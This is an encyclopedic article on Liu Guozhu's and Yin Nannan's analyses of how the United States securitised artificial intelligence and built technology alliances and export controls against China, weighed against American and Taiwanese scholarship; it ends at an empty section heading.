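# Liu Guozhu on artificial intelligence in US national security strategy and US–China competition

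## 2017 to 2020: AI enters US national security strategy, and Liu's first reading of it

Liu Guozhu is a historian of US foreign policy at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. Since 2020 he has written, often with Yin Nannan, about how Washington ties artificial intelligence (AI) to its rivalry with China. This work also covers other emerging technologies (new technologies whose effects are still uncertain), such as quantum computing and biotechnology. The American policy he studies took shape quickly. In 2014 a US defense secretary spoke of robotics and big data as ways to stay ahead of other armies. By March 2021 a commission set up by Congress was warning that the country was not ready to compete in AI, chiefly with China.

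### Liu and his co-author

Liu turned to AI late in his career, after working on Cold War history. According to Zhejiang University, whose history department he joined in December 2006, he taught at Hebei Normal University for about fifteen years, became a professor there in 2001, and received his doctorate from Nankai University in 2004. His 2005 book is about the Peace Corps, the US volunteer programme, during the Cold War. His articles up to 2010 cover Eisenhower's foreign aid and the National Endowment for Democracy, which gives American money to political groups abroad. Most of this work examines how US governments historically sought influence by means other than force.

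Yin was a doctoral student and Liu a professor at the university's Center for American Studies when they published *塑造大国竞争的工具* ("Shaping a tool of great-power competition"), a paper on technology alliances (Yin and Liu, 2021). They worked as diplomatic historians would, from presidential speeches, official strategy texts, articles by the president's advisers and think-tank reports, and they say little about how AI systems work. They acknowledge a grant from a Chinese state programme for "high-end" think tanks, and they close by urging Chinese scholars and strategists to take the subject seriously. The grant places the paper in policy research for a Chinese audience, where the practical question is what the United States will do next, but it is not evidence that anyone dictated the findings. Earlier in 2021, Yin and Liu published on US technology governance. In 2020, Liu wrote alone on the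 Trump administration's technonationalism, the treatment of technological strength as a national asset to build at home and keep from rivals.

### Great-power competition and securitisation

Great-power competition is the US doctrine, official since 2017, that rivalry with China and Russia is the main problem of national security. It replaced terrorism, which had been the main concern since 2001, and changed how defense planners judged technology. A better drone or translation program is useful against a terrorist group, but against a state of comparable strength planners also have to ask who is ahead. They can therefore see Chinese progress in AI as an American loss even where nobody has used it against the United States. Ely Ratner, who later advised the Biden administration on China, told a Senate committee in January 2019 that the tension between the two countries was structural and deepening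 in security, economics, technology and ideology. Yin and Liu quote this testimony to show that the hard line on China did not depend on Donald Trump.

Securitisation is a term from the Copenhagen School of security studies, whose best-known members are Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. It means presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. Someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valued, such as the state or its way of life. The attempt succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim, which gives the speaker room for measures that ordinary politics would not have allowed, such as secrecy, emergency funding or a ban on trade.

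By design, securitisation theory does not address whether the danger is real. An analyst can show that US officials securitised AI without showing that they were wrong about China, which would take separate evidence about Chinese capabilities and intentions. Chinese writing on US policy nevertheless often uses "securitisation" as a criticism. Yin and Liu describe the Trump administration's "pan-securitisation" (泛安全化), meaning that it treated matters as security issues when they were not, and cite Liu's own article on technonationalism there.

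### From the Third Offset to the national security commission

In Pentagon usage, an "offset" makes up for an opponent's larger numbers with better technology. Nuclear weapons served that purpose against the Soviet army in the 1950s, as did precision weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. In November 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a Defense Innovation Initiative at the Reagan National Defense Forum and said he hoped it would grow into a third offset. *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* ("The trend toward AI in US military strategy and its effects"; Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao, 2024), which gives a full Chinese account of what followed, counts AI among the initiative's priority technologies. But Hagel's own list was robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing. He named China and Russia as the states trying to close the gap. Defense planners were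 therefore connecting new technology with Chinese military power before the Trump administration, although in 2014 no national doctrine supported that connection.

In July 2017, China's State Council issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The same month, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan published a Harvard study of AI and national security for the US intelligence agencies' research arm. They judged AI's potential to be on a par with that of nuclear weapons and aircraft.

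The Trump administration's National Security Strategy of December 2017 made great-power competition official, stating that China and Russia "challenge American power, influence, and interests". AI is less prominent in the strategy than the document's later reputation might suggest. The first passage to mention it promises priority to emerging technologies that matter for growth and security, and lists AI last of eight, after data science, encryption, gene editing and others. The second, on intelligence, warns that risks will grow as "competitors" combine personal and commercial data with analysis based on AI and machine learning. It gives the example of China using data and AI to rate its citizens' loyalty.

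Both passages are more pointed in Chinese. Liu Shengxiang and Li shorten the list of eight to computing and AI, and their quotation of the warning names China and Russia as the competitors. The gist is still accurate, since the strategy as a whole makes clear who the competitors are. But someone who read only the Chinese version would wrongly think that AI already had a central place in 2017.

The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy followed in January 2018. Its public summary contains the plainest statement of the new doctrine: "Inter-state strategic competition, not terrorism, is now the primary concern". It describes China as a strategic competitor that uses "predatory economics" against its neighbours. It again lists AI with seven other technologies, among them robotics, hypersonic weapons and biotechnology, that are meant to let the United States win the wars of the future. The department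 also promised to invest broadly in military uses of autonomy, AI and machine learning, and to adopt commercial breakthroughs quickly. That last promise matters for what came later because, if the decisive advances come from private firms, a government that wants to keep them from a rival has to concern itself with civilian research, investment and trade.

Liu Shengxiang and Li read the summary as evidence of an American crisis of confidence, and they quote it as predicting that the United States will soon lose its military advantage. In the English text, that loss is conditional on a lack of "sustained and predictable investment". The Defense Department had an obvious reason to write this because it asks Congress for money. It may also have believed the warning, and the document alone can't show how much of it came from fear and how much from the department's interest in a larger budget.

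In June 2018 the Pentagon founded a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate AI work across the armed services, pool data, supply common tools and processes, and keep a body of experts whom other offices could consult. In September the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, announced AI Next, a programme of more than fifty projects worth more than $2 billion over several years. This is a modest sum beside the defense budget, but as Liu Shengxiang and Li point out, DARPA reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership and is separate from routine weapons development, so its choice of AI was a signal about priorities.

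The Pentagon's first AI strategy bears the date 2018, though the public summary appeared only on 12 February 2019. Here AI is no longer one item on a list. The authors set out five lines of work:

- put AI to use in key military missions;
- build common foundations of data and tools, so that units can experiment on their own;
- train a workforce;
- cooperate with companies, universities and allies;
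- lead in military ethics and AI safety.

They also had more modest aims, such as faster paperwork and less repetitive labour, so that people could spend their time on judgement. They were direct about China, writing that Chinese and Russian investment in military AI threatens to "erode our technological and operational advantages" and to destabilise the "free and open international order". The second phrase extends the threat from a military advantage to the international order, which gives other countries a reason to be concerned too.

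One day earlier Trump had signed an executive order on American leadership in AI. The order is mostly a civilian document. Trump told federal agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets, open government data and computing to researchers, help write technical standards, train workers and foster public trust, but he provided no new money. The order does not mention China, though its last principle is to promote an international environment that opens foreign markets to American AI while keeping critical technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". These goals conflict, since the largest of those markets was also the chief competitor, and the order gives no rule for choosing between the two goals.

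In late 2019, many people in Washington thought all this fell short of a strategy. A former defense secretary wrote in the preface to the Atlantic Council's *A Candle in the Dark* (2019) that a coherent statement of US policy on AI "has yet to materialize", and called the lack of a whole-of-government approach especially troubling given competition with China and Russia. This complaint is a reason to be cautious about any account, Chinese or American, that treats the documents of 2017 to 2019 as steps in one plan. They came from different offices with different budgets, and the main thing they had in common was how they described the rival.

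American assessments of the country's technological lead were becoming more pessimistic. In September 2019 General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it was no exaggeration to speak of a new Sputnik moment, a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. In October 2020 the White House issued a National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies, which again described the American lead as under growing challenge from strategic competitors. *特朗普政府时期美国科技战略解析* ("An analysis of US technology strategy under Trump"; Huang, 2022) opens with both events. Huang Zhaolong sees in the policy of those years a double logic of strengthening oneself and weakening the other. Strengthening oneself includes research funding, incentives for innovation and the recruitment of talent, while weakening the other consists of measures against foreign competitors.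 The executive order of 2019 fits this description well, since most of it deals with strengthening the United States and one important clause deals with foreign competitors.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defense act of August 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The vice chair was Robert Work, who had been the leading advocate of the Third Offset as deputy secretary of defense. Liu Shengxiang and Li list the commission and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center among the bodies responsible for AI in the Pentagon's reorganisation. This overstates the commission's power, because it was an independent advisory body that could only make recommendations.

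In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States as the leading AI power within a decade. They wanted Washington to double non-defense spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. They also proposed that the United States lead a coalition on emerging technologies and found a multilateral AI research institute. Yin and Liu discuss these last two proposals in their paper on alliances. Just over six years after Hagel's speech, AI had gone from a means of improving weapons to a reason for reorganising research funding, industry and foreign policy.

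The commissioners also considered the dangers of the race they were recommending. They asked Washington to affirm that only human beings may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Moscow and Beijing. These proposals concern strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear powers have little reason to strike first or to race for more arms. Chinese scholars had also raised the problem. In *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, Cai suggests that a new cold war driven by AI may already have begun, and reports that AI and unmanned vehicles have been described as a "second nuclear weapon". One weakness of the comparison is that states can count warheads, but nobody can inspect and count software in the same way. Liu Shengxiang and Li base their concern on that difference. They argue that AI spreads easily and is hard to trace to its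 user, so it weakens nuclear deterrence, which works only if an attacker expects to be identified and punished.

### The 2020 article and the reading of AI as securitisation

Liu's first known study of these developments appeared before the NSCAI had finished its work. Liu Guozhu and Yin Nannan published 《美国国家安全认知的新视阈：人工智能与国家安全》 (roughly, "A new field of vision in US national security thinking: artificial intelligence and national security") in the second 2020 issue of 国际安全研究, a Chinese journal of international security studies. The title indicates a study of how Americans perceive AI rather than of what AI can do on a battlefield.

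Later scholars cite the article without summarising it. Liu Shengxiang and Li group it with two other studies of American AI and national security, one on the US military's ethical principles for AI and one on the Biden administration's technological competition with China. They say that these studies stress how AI adds to US power and how it "threatens" competitors. This is weak evidence of the article's own thesis, because a single description is unlikely to fit all three studies equally well. It also does not establish why Liu and Yin thought AI decisive, which American texts they relied on, or whether they warned of an arms race. The article came out before the technology strategy of October 2020 and the NSCAI's final report, so it can only have dealt with the earlier and less settled phase of US policy.

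Du (2019), in *Confrontation or Dialogue*, makes a more detailed argument about that phase. Du Changqing, who taught strategic studies at the National Defense University in Taiwan, explicitly treats the American documents as securitisation. At the domestic level, Du examines official US texts on AI that had already entered the government's agenda and sorts their key words into national interest, national security and source of threat. Du does this to show how officials phrase the danger, whom they address and what policy they want. At the international level, Du asks whether countries friendly to the United States, such as Germany, France and Japan, accept the threat as Washington describes it and are willing to cooperate and share the risk.

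Applied to the executive order of February 2019, Du's scheme would put economic growth and quality of life under national interest, the protection of critical AI technology under national security, and "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" under source of threat. Most of the order's text concerns interest and very little concerns threat, while the Pentagon's summary, published the following day, emphasises threat over interest. The two documents therefore securitise AI to quite different degrees. Government funding for AI and other scientific and technical fields comes at the beginning of the sequence Du reconstructs, which suggests that funding and security language developed together.

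The second half of Du's design is more valuable because it tests whether an audience was persuaded, in this case Berlin, Paris and Tokyo. Many studies of securitisation examine only what officials say, and it is easy to find officials who call something a threat. The test is limited because an ally may go along with Washington because it fears China itself, wants American protection, or expects its own firms to gain, and its official statements will sound much the same in each case. Still, it draws attention to the allies, whose consent the United States would need to keep technology out of Chinese hands. Du's work also shows that mainland scholars are not the only ones who read US AI policy as securitisation. Du is at Taiwan's military university, and since Taiwan depends on American support for its security, a scholar there has no evident motive to dismiss US warnings about China as a pretext.

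Another study from Taiwan takes a milder view of American conduct. Chang Kai-ming (2022), in *美國國家人工智慧戰略中的對中競逐意涵* ("Competition with China in the US national AI strategy"), agrees that Washington came to see Chinese progress in AI as a security threat and China as its main rival, but describes the response as soft balancing, which means hindering a rival by diplomatic and economic means while avoiding direct confrontation. The two countries still shared many interests, so the United States coordinated with other governments and used economic sanctions to slow Chinese research. Liu Shengxiang and Li, who focus on the armed forces, describe the same years as preparation for war-fighting superiority. The two accounts are compatible because they draw on different parts of the government, and neither covers the whole US response.

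Zeng Jinghan's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) applies the same framework to China and finds that the central government securitised AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Zeng traces this to old Chinese anxieties about technology and to the regime's concern for its own security. The finding complicates any account in which the United States alone turned a neutral technology into a matter of survival. Officials in each country could cite the other's plans as proof of a threat.

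## Early 2021: why Yin and Liu thought US technology governance served rivalry

In early 2021 Yin and Liu moved from studying how Washington described technology to studying how it governed technology. Their paper 《美国新兴技术治理的理念与实践》 ("The ideas and practice of US governance of emerging technologies") came out in that year's second issue of 国际展望, a Chinese journal of international affairs. Technology governance here means the laws, agencies, standards and funding a state uses to steer and restrain a technology, so it includes research grants as well as bans. Technonationalism, the subject of Liu's 2020 article on the Trump administration, uses those tools to build national strength, so a government may judge a safety standard partly by how much it harms a foreign supplier.

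Yin and Liu hold that US technology governance is protectionist and serves the national security strategy. They also think that it lags behind the technology and that the agencies responsible coordinate badly.

### From uncertainty to securitisation

Yin and Liu start from the uncertainty of new technologies, which strains rules that legislators wrote for older products. A government that regulates early may block something useful, but if it waits, the technology may become too widespread to restrain. AI is especially hard to regulate because it is not a single product. *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), compares it to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a nuclear device. The same image-recognition method can sort holiday photographs or find targets in satellite pictures,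 so a rule about the method affects both uses.

Yin and Liu link governance to security strategy by drawing on the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, the annual law on Pentagon policy and spending. They misread section 1058 as a plan to station US forces in countries whose 5G or 6G phone networks contain risky equipment. The section instead says that before the Pentagon permanently bases a major weapon system or a force of battalion size in such a country, the defense secretary must consider the danger from "at-risk vendors, including Huawei and ZTE", and any steps to reduce it. Exercises and short deployments are exempt.

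The Multilateral Semiconductors Security Fund, in the same act, is much better evidence for their case. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the Treasury may create a fund to help the United States and its partners develop and adopt secure chips and supply chains. The State Department can spend the money only after it reaches an agreement with partner governments and makes sure that each one's restrictions on chip exports to China are "substantively equivalent" to US policy. The fund thus uses subsidies to spread US export controls (rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods and know-how abroad). But Congress had only authorised the fund, and the money depended on a later appropriation. Lawmakers foresaw that the Treasury might never set up the fund, and they required a written explanation every year until it did.

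Yin and Liu treat the act as a sign of how Joe Biden would govern. But Towell (2021), in *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act*, records that Congress passed it over Donald Trump's veto, though it broadly followed Trump's own defense budget request. It became law on 1 January 2021, before Biden took office. The act is therefore evidence of what Congress wanted. It still supports Yin and Liu's view, since a policy with support in both parties was likely to outlast a change of president.

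Yin and Liu do not cite the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which would have supported their argument better than section 1058. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, lists the act among the powers that let officials control military goods, goods with both civilian and military uses, and some purely commercial ones. Edward Royce, who then chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, said the law closed gaps through which AI and advanced chips could reach "potential adversaries such as Beijing".

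American writers largely agree with Yin and Liu about the federal government's competence in governing technology. CSIS's *Twin Pillars*, which the two quote, called its record on emerging technologies "at best a mixed case" and inadequate overall. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, similarly argued that Congress cannot keep up and hands most decisions to agencies, which are also overwhelmed. Thierer also notes that digital technologies build on one another and blur the lines between sectors. This helps explain why policy is fragmented, because a phone app that uses AI to read medical scans could concern health, privacy and communications regulators at once.

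These criticisms are hard to reconcile with the charge that governance serves a strategy, because a government that cannot coordinate its own agencies seems unlikely to carry out a single plan against China. Both claims could be true if the measures aimed at China work better than the rest of technology governance. A few officials can refuse an export licence, but rules for the safe use of AI need many regulators to agree.

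Yin and Liu also argue that governments around the world are securitising technology, and that this obstructs cooperation even between the United States and its allies. Once officials have called a technology a matter of national survival, sharing data or accepting a foreign standard looks like a concession. Under Section 1058, for example, if an ally chooses Huawei because the equipment is cheap, the Pentagon must count that choice as a risk before it bases more troops there.

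Scientific exchange has suffered too. Heeks and He (2024), in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, describe the China Initiative, a US investigation programme that critics accused of racial profiling. Some Chinese-American scientists reported fear and anxiety that made them consider leaving the country or no longer applying for federal grants. Heeks and He also cite research finding that the break in collaboration lowers scientific output in both countries. Officials had a reason to be suspicious, because China's civil-military fusion policy is meant to transfer civilian advances to the armed forces.

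### When safety rules look like weapons

Yin and Liu cite Kania's *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution* (2017) for their main passage on AI. The words they quote do not appear in that article, though its argument is closely relevant to theirs. Kania thought a ban on autonomous weapons was unlikely because major powers would not accept limits on capabilities they considered critical to their future strength. Kania added that technical progress could overtake any treaty.

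Yin and Liu claim that securitisation obstructs cooperation in general. One can infer that it should also obstruct agreement on AI safety. For example, the United States and China might discuss a rule requiring each to test military AI thoroughly before using it. Both would be safer if both complied, but testing takes time, and proving compliance could reveal what a system can do. If each government suspects that the other wants the rule to slow it down or inspect its systems, both may refuse to agree.

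CSET's *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a trade-off in sincere cooperation. Joint work on safety can reduce accidents and miscalculation, but it may also make machine learning more reliable and so help a competitor field military systems sooner. A technonationalist government would then have a reason not to share its best safety methods. In 2018 CNAS had already warned of a "race to the bottom" in AI safety, in which countries that expect large gains from being first neglect reliability.

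Kania was more hopeful about narrower measures that would not require any country to give up a weapon. The United States, China and Russia still shared a basic commitment to strategic stability, and none of them wanted to escalate a conflict by accident. Kania proposed that their armed forces test AI under uncontrolled conditions, check its results independently, make its decisions explainable and build in "circuit breakers" against unintended engagements.

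In January 2021, CNAS (2021) made a related proposal for confidence-building measures, such as sharing information and giving notice about military AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* traces these measures to the Cold War. This history counts against a strong version of Yin and Liu's claim, because the United States and the Soviet Union treated almost everything about each other as a security matter and still thought some arrangements were worth making.

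Securitisation probably blocks some agreements more than others. Two hostile governments can both want to avoid an accidental war, but they have less to gain from a rule that limits their power or challenges their political system. CNAS (2025) sees no incentives for the United States and China to cooperate substantively on the future of states that govern with the help of technology. The editors of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expect the race towards AI with general, human-like abilities to intensify. Sarah Kreps, a contributor, questions the premise that a race is dangerous, arguing that faster development could make the strategic balance more stable.

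### What they expected of Biden

Yin and Liu had five expectations of the new administration:

- multilateral limits on China;
- flexible measures beside hard ones;
- a rebuilt council of science advisers;
- stricter review of new technology;
- a return to basic research.

Together, these expectations amount to a forecast that Biden would continue the rivalry but change the methods. It is easy to check whether a president has appointed a council, but the expectation that he would combine flexible and hard measures could hardly fail, because almost any China policy does. The council and the return to basic research would also address the domestic weaknesses that Yin and Liu had criticised. Better advice might help the government keep up with technology, whatever its China policy.

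### Protectionism and the case for controls

American supporters of controls argue that AI has important military uses and that China is advancing quickly. CNAS judged in 2018 that leadership in AI could become increasingly necessary for effective armed forces, and that China was much better than the United States at connecting private companies with the military.

Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, the NSCAI's chairman, went further in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020). They called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and national security uses of AI, and thought it was on course to overtake the United States within a decade. They noted that Chinese teams had taken the top five places in a 2018 facial-recognition competition, and that DJI, a Shenzhen company, had been the US Army's major supplier of commercial drones until 2017. But much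 of their other evidence, such as the number of people who pay by phone, measures the size of a consumer market and is weak evidence of military strength.

Allison and Schmidt expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced semiconductors for another decade, so Washington could still withhold chips. Chips are also easier to control than software. CNAS explains that training a powerful AI system takes large amounts of specialised hardware, while the finished system is software that others can copy and run with far less hardware.

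According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, looser rules before 2018 let American firms sell widely in China, which helped the country develop some competitive capabilities. Sponsors of a Senate bill in the 119th U.S. Congress, which began in 2025, made the same case for strict controls on chipmaking equipment, which they called a "bipartisan priority across multiple administrations".

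Protectionism usually means shielding domestic producers from foreign competition, and much of this policy does not do that. Export controls took customers away from American firms, and the Congressional Research Service notes that these firms had earned revenue from sales to China. The United States also had no leading 5G manufacturer to protect. Allison and Schmidt counted two Chinese companies and no American one among the top four, so restrictions on Huawei would mostly have helped firms from other countries.

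Technonationalism is the more accurate of Yin and Liu's two terms. It describes a government that accepts commercial losses to stay ahead, and so can extend controls to purely commercial goods. Cai Cuihong and Wang Biye (2025) make a sharper criticism in *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* ("The 'war-like' strategy in US technology competition with China"). They argue that Washington fears losing its hegemony as the gap with China narrows, and that it now applies the classic wartime methods of attrition, denial, punishment and risk to the technology contest. In their view, it wants to have key technologies to itself and to have the power to set standards.

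The controls alone cannot prove that the US was defending its primacy, because a government defending its security would also stop the sale of the most advanced chips. The two motives should lead to different policies on goods with little military value, which a government defending its security would have no strong reason to restrict.

### The critique of the "AI cold war" story

The security case also depends on how strong China is, and a group of scholars thinks Americans have exaggerated its strength. Heeks and He trace the phrase "AI cold war" to a *Wired* article of October 2018. They distinguish it from "AI race" because "cold war" frames the rivalry as a matter of security.

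Bryson and Malikova (2021), in *Is There an AI Cold War?*, tested the idea that two powers dominate AI, using two measures that its supporters often cite: internationally registered AI patents and the market value of the companies that hold them. They compared the United States, China, the European Union and the rest of the world, and found no strong two-way division. They concluded that "Chinese capacity has been exaggerated" and that people had underrated other regions. They had become suspicious after a graphic circulated at policy conferences grouped all of Asia's big technology companies under the label "China", which made the country look similar in scale to the United States. Someone had added the label after the original research.

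Bryson and Malikova admit that both measures are imperfect. Some firms keep their inventions secret instead of patenting them, and share prices shift with what is popular among investors. Neither measure shows what an army can do with AI. Bryson and Malikova also accept that some of the security concerns are genuine.

Later studies that Heeks and He review suggest the same. One counted 61 notable machine-learning models from the United States and 15 from China. Another examined Chinese-language articles by military experts, most of whom saw serious barriers to using AI in China's armed forces. Heeks and He also recall the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when inflated estimates of Soviet strength shaped American policy. However, the studies describe the years up to 2024, while Allison and Schmidt were predicting the decade ahead. A country with fewer notable models can still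 be catching up, or already lead in a field such as facial recognition.

Heeks and He report that critics accuse American technology companies of invoking China to avoid regulation and obtain public money, usually citing the NSCAI under Schmidt as an example. The critics have interests too. Malikova worked for the European Commission's competition department, which polices the same companies, though Malikova's paper gives only personal views. Such interests are a reason to check a claim about China, but they do not show that it is false.

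In the journal version of their review, He and Heeks (2025) add that a two-power story may misrepresent how AI capabilities are distributed globally. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* questions whether AI has a finish line, and CSET's *National Power After AI* criticizes the simple race view for ignoring the accidents and new vulnerabilities that come with adopting AI quickly. If there is no finish line, a government gains less from being first and has less reason to neglect safety.

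The critique weakens the case for the broadest controls, but it does not establish Yin and Liu's charge of protectionism. Officials who overestimate a rival may restrict trade out of fear, with no wish to protect an industry.

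## Late 2021: technology alliances as a tool of competition with China

Early in 2021 Yin and Liu had forecast that Biden would seek multilateral limits on China. In their next paper, they expected these limits to take the form of a technology alliance, a group of states that coordinates export controls, investment screening and technical standards. No such alliance existed yet, and they pieced together its outline from official texts and think-tank reports. They concede that only the think tanks had formally set out an alliance strategy, so some of what they call Biden's plan was advice that the administration had not yet taken. Their best official evidence is the Strategic Competition Act, a bill that contained several of the think tanks' main proposals and that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved by 21 votes to 1 in April 2021.

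### Why Biden preferred selective decoupling

In Yin and Liu's view, Biden shared Trump's aim of holding back Chinese technology but rejected his method. They describe Trump's policy as full decoupling, a technological blockade that the United States imposed alone. Biden's advisers preferred selective decoupling, which means cutting technological ties with China only in chosen fields.

Their objections were mostly practical. American companies wanted to sell in China and keep working with Chinese researchers. If Washington restricted joint research in fields where other countries led, it could lose access to the newest work and drive talented people elsewhere. Biden's side was also more confident. In November 2020 a working group led by Susan Shirk, a China specialist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote that the United States still led the world in AI and that China led only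 in particular fields such as facial recognition. A government that believes this can leave most exchanges alone and guard the few areas that matter. Yin and Liu treat this confidence as the starting point of Biden's policy. They also cite the NSCAI, whose final report was much gloomier, without reconciling the two.

They probably overstate the contrast with Trump. US goods trade with China totaled about $557 billion in 2020, compared with $578 billion in 2016, the year before Trump took office, according to the Census Bureau figures that Chang reproduces. Nearly nine in ten American companies in China told a business council in 2020 that they had no plans to move production out. Trade in advanced technology may have fallen faster than total trade, but the two economies were far from fully decoupled.

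The slogan for the selective approach was "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙), which Yin and Liu trace to the American analyst Samm Sacks in 2018. The yard holds the technologies that bear directly on national security, and the fence is the set of controls around them. Everything outside the yard stays open to China. A group led by Eric Schmidt proposed four tests for deciding what belongs inside:

- Chokepoint: would the failure of this one technology bring down a larger part of the economy?
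- Competitive moat: does a lead in this field give the United States a strong defensive advantage?
- Wartime risk: could the technology directly threaten national security in an emergency?
- Accelerant: does it speed up American innovation as a whole?

Almost anything useful could pass the last test. AI passes easily, as do the chips, data and cloud services it depends on. If officials applied the test loosely, the yard would be large and selective decoupling would be closer to full decoupling.

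### How the alliance would work

Ely Ratner had argued that American defences alone would fail because China could easily get key technologies from other advanced economies. American sellers would lose the business, and China would still get the technology. Yin and Liu therefore see allies as necessary to selective decoupling, and they describe three kinds of joint work.

Members would begin by gathering data on how technology and know-how reach China and building a common record of these transfers, initially among the United States, Germany, Britain, Japan, Canada, France and Australia. Yin and Liu say the real purpose is to plant a false belief in a "China threat". The proposal they quote refers only to reliable data and analysis, which might help to settle whether the threat is false.

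Members would also coordinate their investment screening, in which governments review foreign purchases of domestic companies. They would agree on which technologies to protect, how to judge the risk of a deal with a Chinese firm, and which exports to refuse. Together they would write technical standards, which set how devices connect or how systems handle data. Companies can sell more easily in countries that adopt their home country's standards. American strategists also hoped to build privacy and other democratic values into the rules for AI before China and Russia could write them.

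Shared values alone would not hold the group together. Chinese products were often cheaper and came with fewer conditions, so allies would need a material reason to give them up. According to Yin and Liu, American planners wanted to offer members more technology exports, lower trade barriers and incentives for joint research.

Some allies had already acted. Japan announced in 2019 that it would tighten its rules on university research with foreign partners, Australia set up a task force on foreign interference in universities, and Canada's intelligence service warned of research theft in 2018. Yin and Liu attribute this to excessive anxiety and strategic misjudgement, which American pressure encouraged. But by their own account, Trump was using economic threats against allies at the time, so it is at least as likely that these governments had worries of their own. Du's test of securitisation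 was whether friendly governments accept Washington's description of the danger, and some of them did, at least in part.

### The example of chips

Semiconductors illustrate how these measures would work together. Yin and Liu write that the United States wants a "collective monopoly" (集体垄断) on specialised knowledge such as how to make chips. Washington would place advanced chips and the machines that make them inside the yard. The other members would adopt the same export rules, so Japanese and European suppliers would have to refuse the same orders as American ones. Joint screening would stop Chinese companies from buying the suppliers instead. Chinese firms would then have to develop their own chips and machines or do without. This would also slow Chinese AI, which needs advanced chips for training.

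Yin and Liu expect serious disruption to China's technological development but do not estimate its scale or duration. Controls also give the target country a reason to catch up. Qiu Jing (2023), a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, reports in *数字时代中美价值观竞争透视* ("US–China values competition in the digital age") that Beijing responded to American export controls by investing more in key technologies and training its own specialists.

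The allied action on chips that Yin and Liu document was a European effort to depend less on others. After Trump restricted chip sales to China, ministers from 17 EU countries met by video in December 2020 and promised to build up Europe's own semiconductor industry. Yin and Liu report a plan to spend €145 billion on it within two or three years. That figure looks like the digital share of the EU's whole pandemic recovery fund, in which case chips would have received only part of it. The ministers' declaration did not commit them to withholding anything from China.

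European critics also objected on commercial grounds, saying that Washington cited security to stop European companies from working with China while granting exemptions to American ones. If an ally refuses a sale and an American competitor then gets a licence for it, the American firm profits at the ally's expense. Europeans would have little reason to join a common framework that did not rule this out.

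### Obstacles to the alliance

Yin and Liu devote the last third of their paper to reasons the alliance might fail. The best documented reason is the struggle over who sets the agenda. European states had handed most digital questions to the EU, yet the American plans gave seats to its leading members and treated the EU as an important participant without a vote. The European Commission wanted "open strategic autonomy", meaning the freedom to make its own choices while trading and cooperating widely. American writers complained that Europeans spent too much time on tax, antitrust and regulation, and too little on common aims for AI. The disagreement was real, since the evidence for it includes the Commission's trade policy review of February 2021 as well as think-tank papers. But it did not have to end the alliance, because a Europe that wants autonomy may also want to depend less on China.

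Chinese scholars saw an opportunity here. *技术权力视角下美国对华技术竞争及中国应对* ("US technology competition with China from the perspective of technological power, and China's response"), translated by CSIS, recommends that Beijing improve relations with US allies and expand economic ties with developing countries.

Yin and Liu's more original point is that the alliance's effectiveness conflicts with its legitimacy. A small group can share intelligence and keep secrets. The usual proposals were a "T-10" of the United States, France, Germany, Japan, Britain, Australia, Canada, South Korea, Finland and Sweden, or a "T-12" that added India and Israel. Both leave out Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya, although American analysts expected much of the digital competition to take place in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. Governments there could conclude that rich countries were keeping technology for themselves.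 But if the alliance admits them, its members will disagree more about values and priorities. Its purpose will also change. A broad democratic coalition would sensibly address standards and the sale of repressive technology, and Yin and Liu argue that blocking China could then no longer be its main aim.

This is mostly reasoning from American proposals, and the paper has no evidence of what officials in Jakarta or Nairobi thought. The paper also mentions a possible solution but does not pursue it. Kurt Campbell, Biden's coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, preferred separate bodies for separate problems to one grand coalition. A few chip-producing states could coordinate exports while a much larger group discussed standards. The T-10 was badly designed for coordinating exports because it did not include the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines,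 or Taiwan, which produces most of the most advanced chips.

The remaining doubt was whether American policy would last. Trump had withdrawn from a series of international agreements, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, admitted that two or three years might not be enough to change how allies saw the United States. Yin and Liu add that Trump was active in politics again and that technonationalism remained strong at home. Spending on partners abroad would also compete with Biden's promise to fix America's domestic problems. The parties were also quarrelling over the liability of internet platforms and the power of Google, which made it harder for Washington to offer other democracies a model.

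The 21–1 committee vote is better evidence of agreement about China than of a lasting commitment to allies. A later president could keep the controls and stop consulting allies. Allies had to worry about this because a company that gives up its Chinese customers may not get them back if US policy changes.

### Soft balancing or containment?

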